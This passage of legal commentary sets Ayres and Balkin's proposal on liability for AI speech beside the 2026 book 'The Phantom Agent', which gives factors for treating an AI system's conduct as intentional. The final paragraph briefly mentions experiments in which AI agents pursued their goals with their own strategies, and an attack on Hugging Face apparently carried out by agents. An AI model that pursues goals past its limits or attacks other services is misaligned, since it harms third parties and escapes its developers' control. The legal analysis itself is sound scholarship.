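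Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's state of mind in defamation cases mainly to protect their liberty. If people could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake, they might stop criticising politicians. A program has no such liberty and isn't frightened into silence. This argument would still work if programs had intentions, so the proposal depends less on their absence than its title suggests. However, fear of lawsuits might lead a developer to block true statements about politicians.

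The presumption about intentions raises a different problem. American law already treats people who injure others as intending any result they know is substantially certain, but many more results are foreseeable. The noise of the door that the parcel robot opens is foreseeable, but not intended under Ward and colleagues' definition. The difference may not matter if a court only has to decide who should compensate the neighbours, but it would if the law punished deliberate harm more severely than carelessness.

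*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a more selective approach. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not make the system a legal person. If a court took this approach to the attack on Hugging Face, METR's evidence about what the agents were trying to find out could be relevant. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a court would mainly ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.
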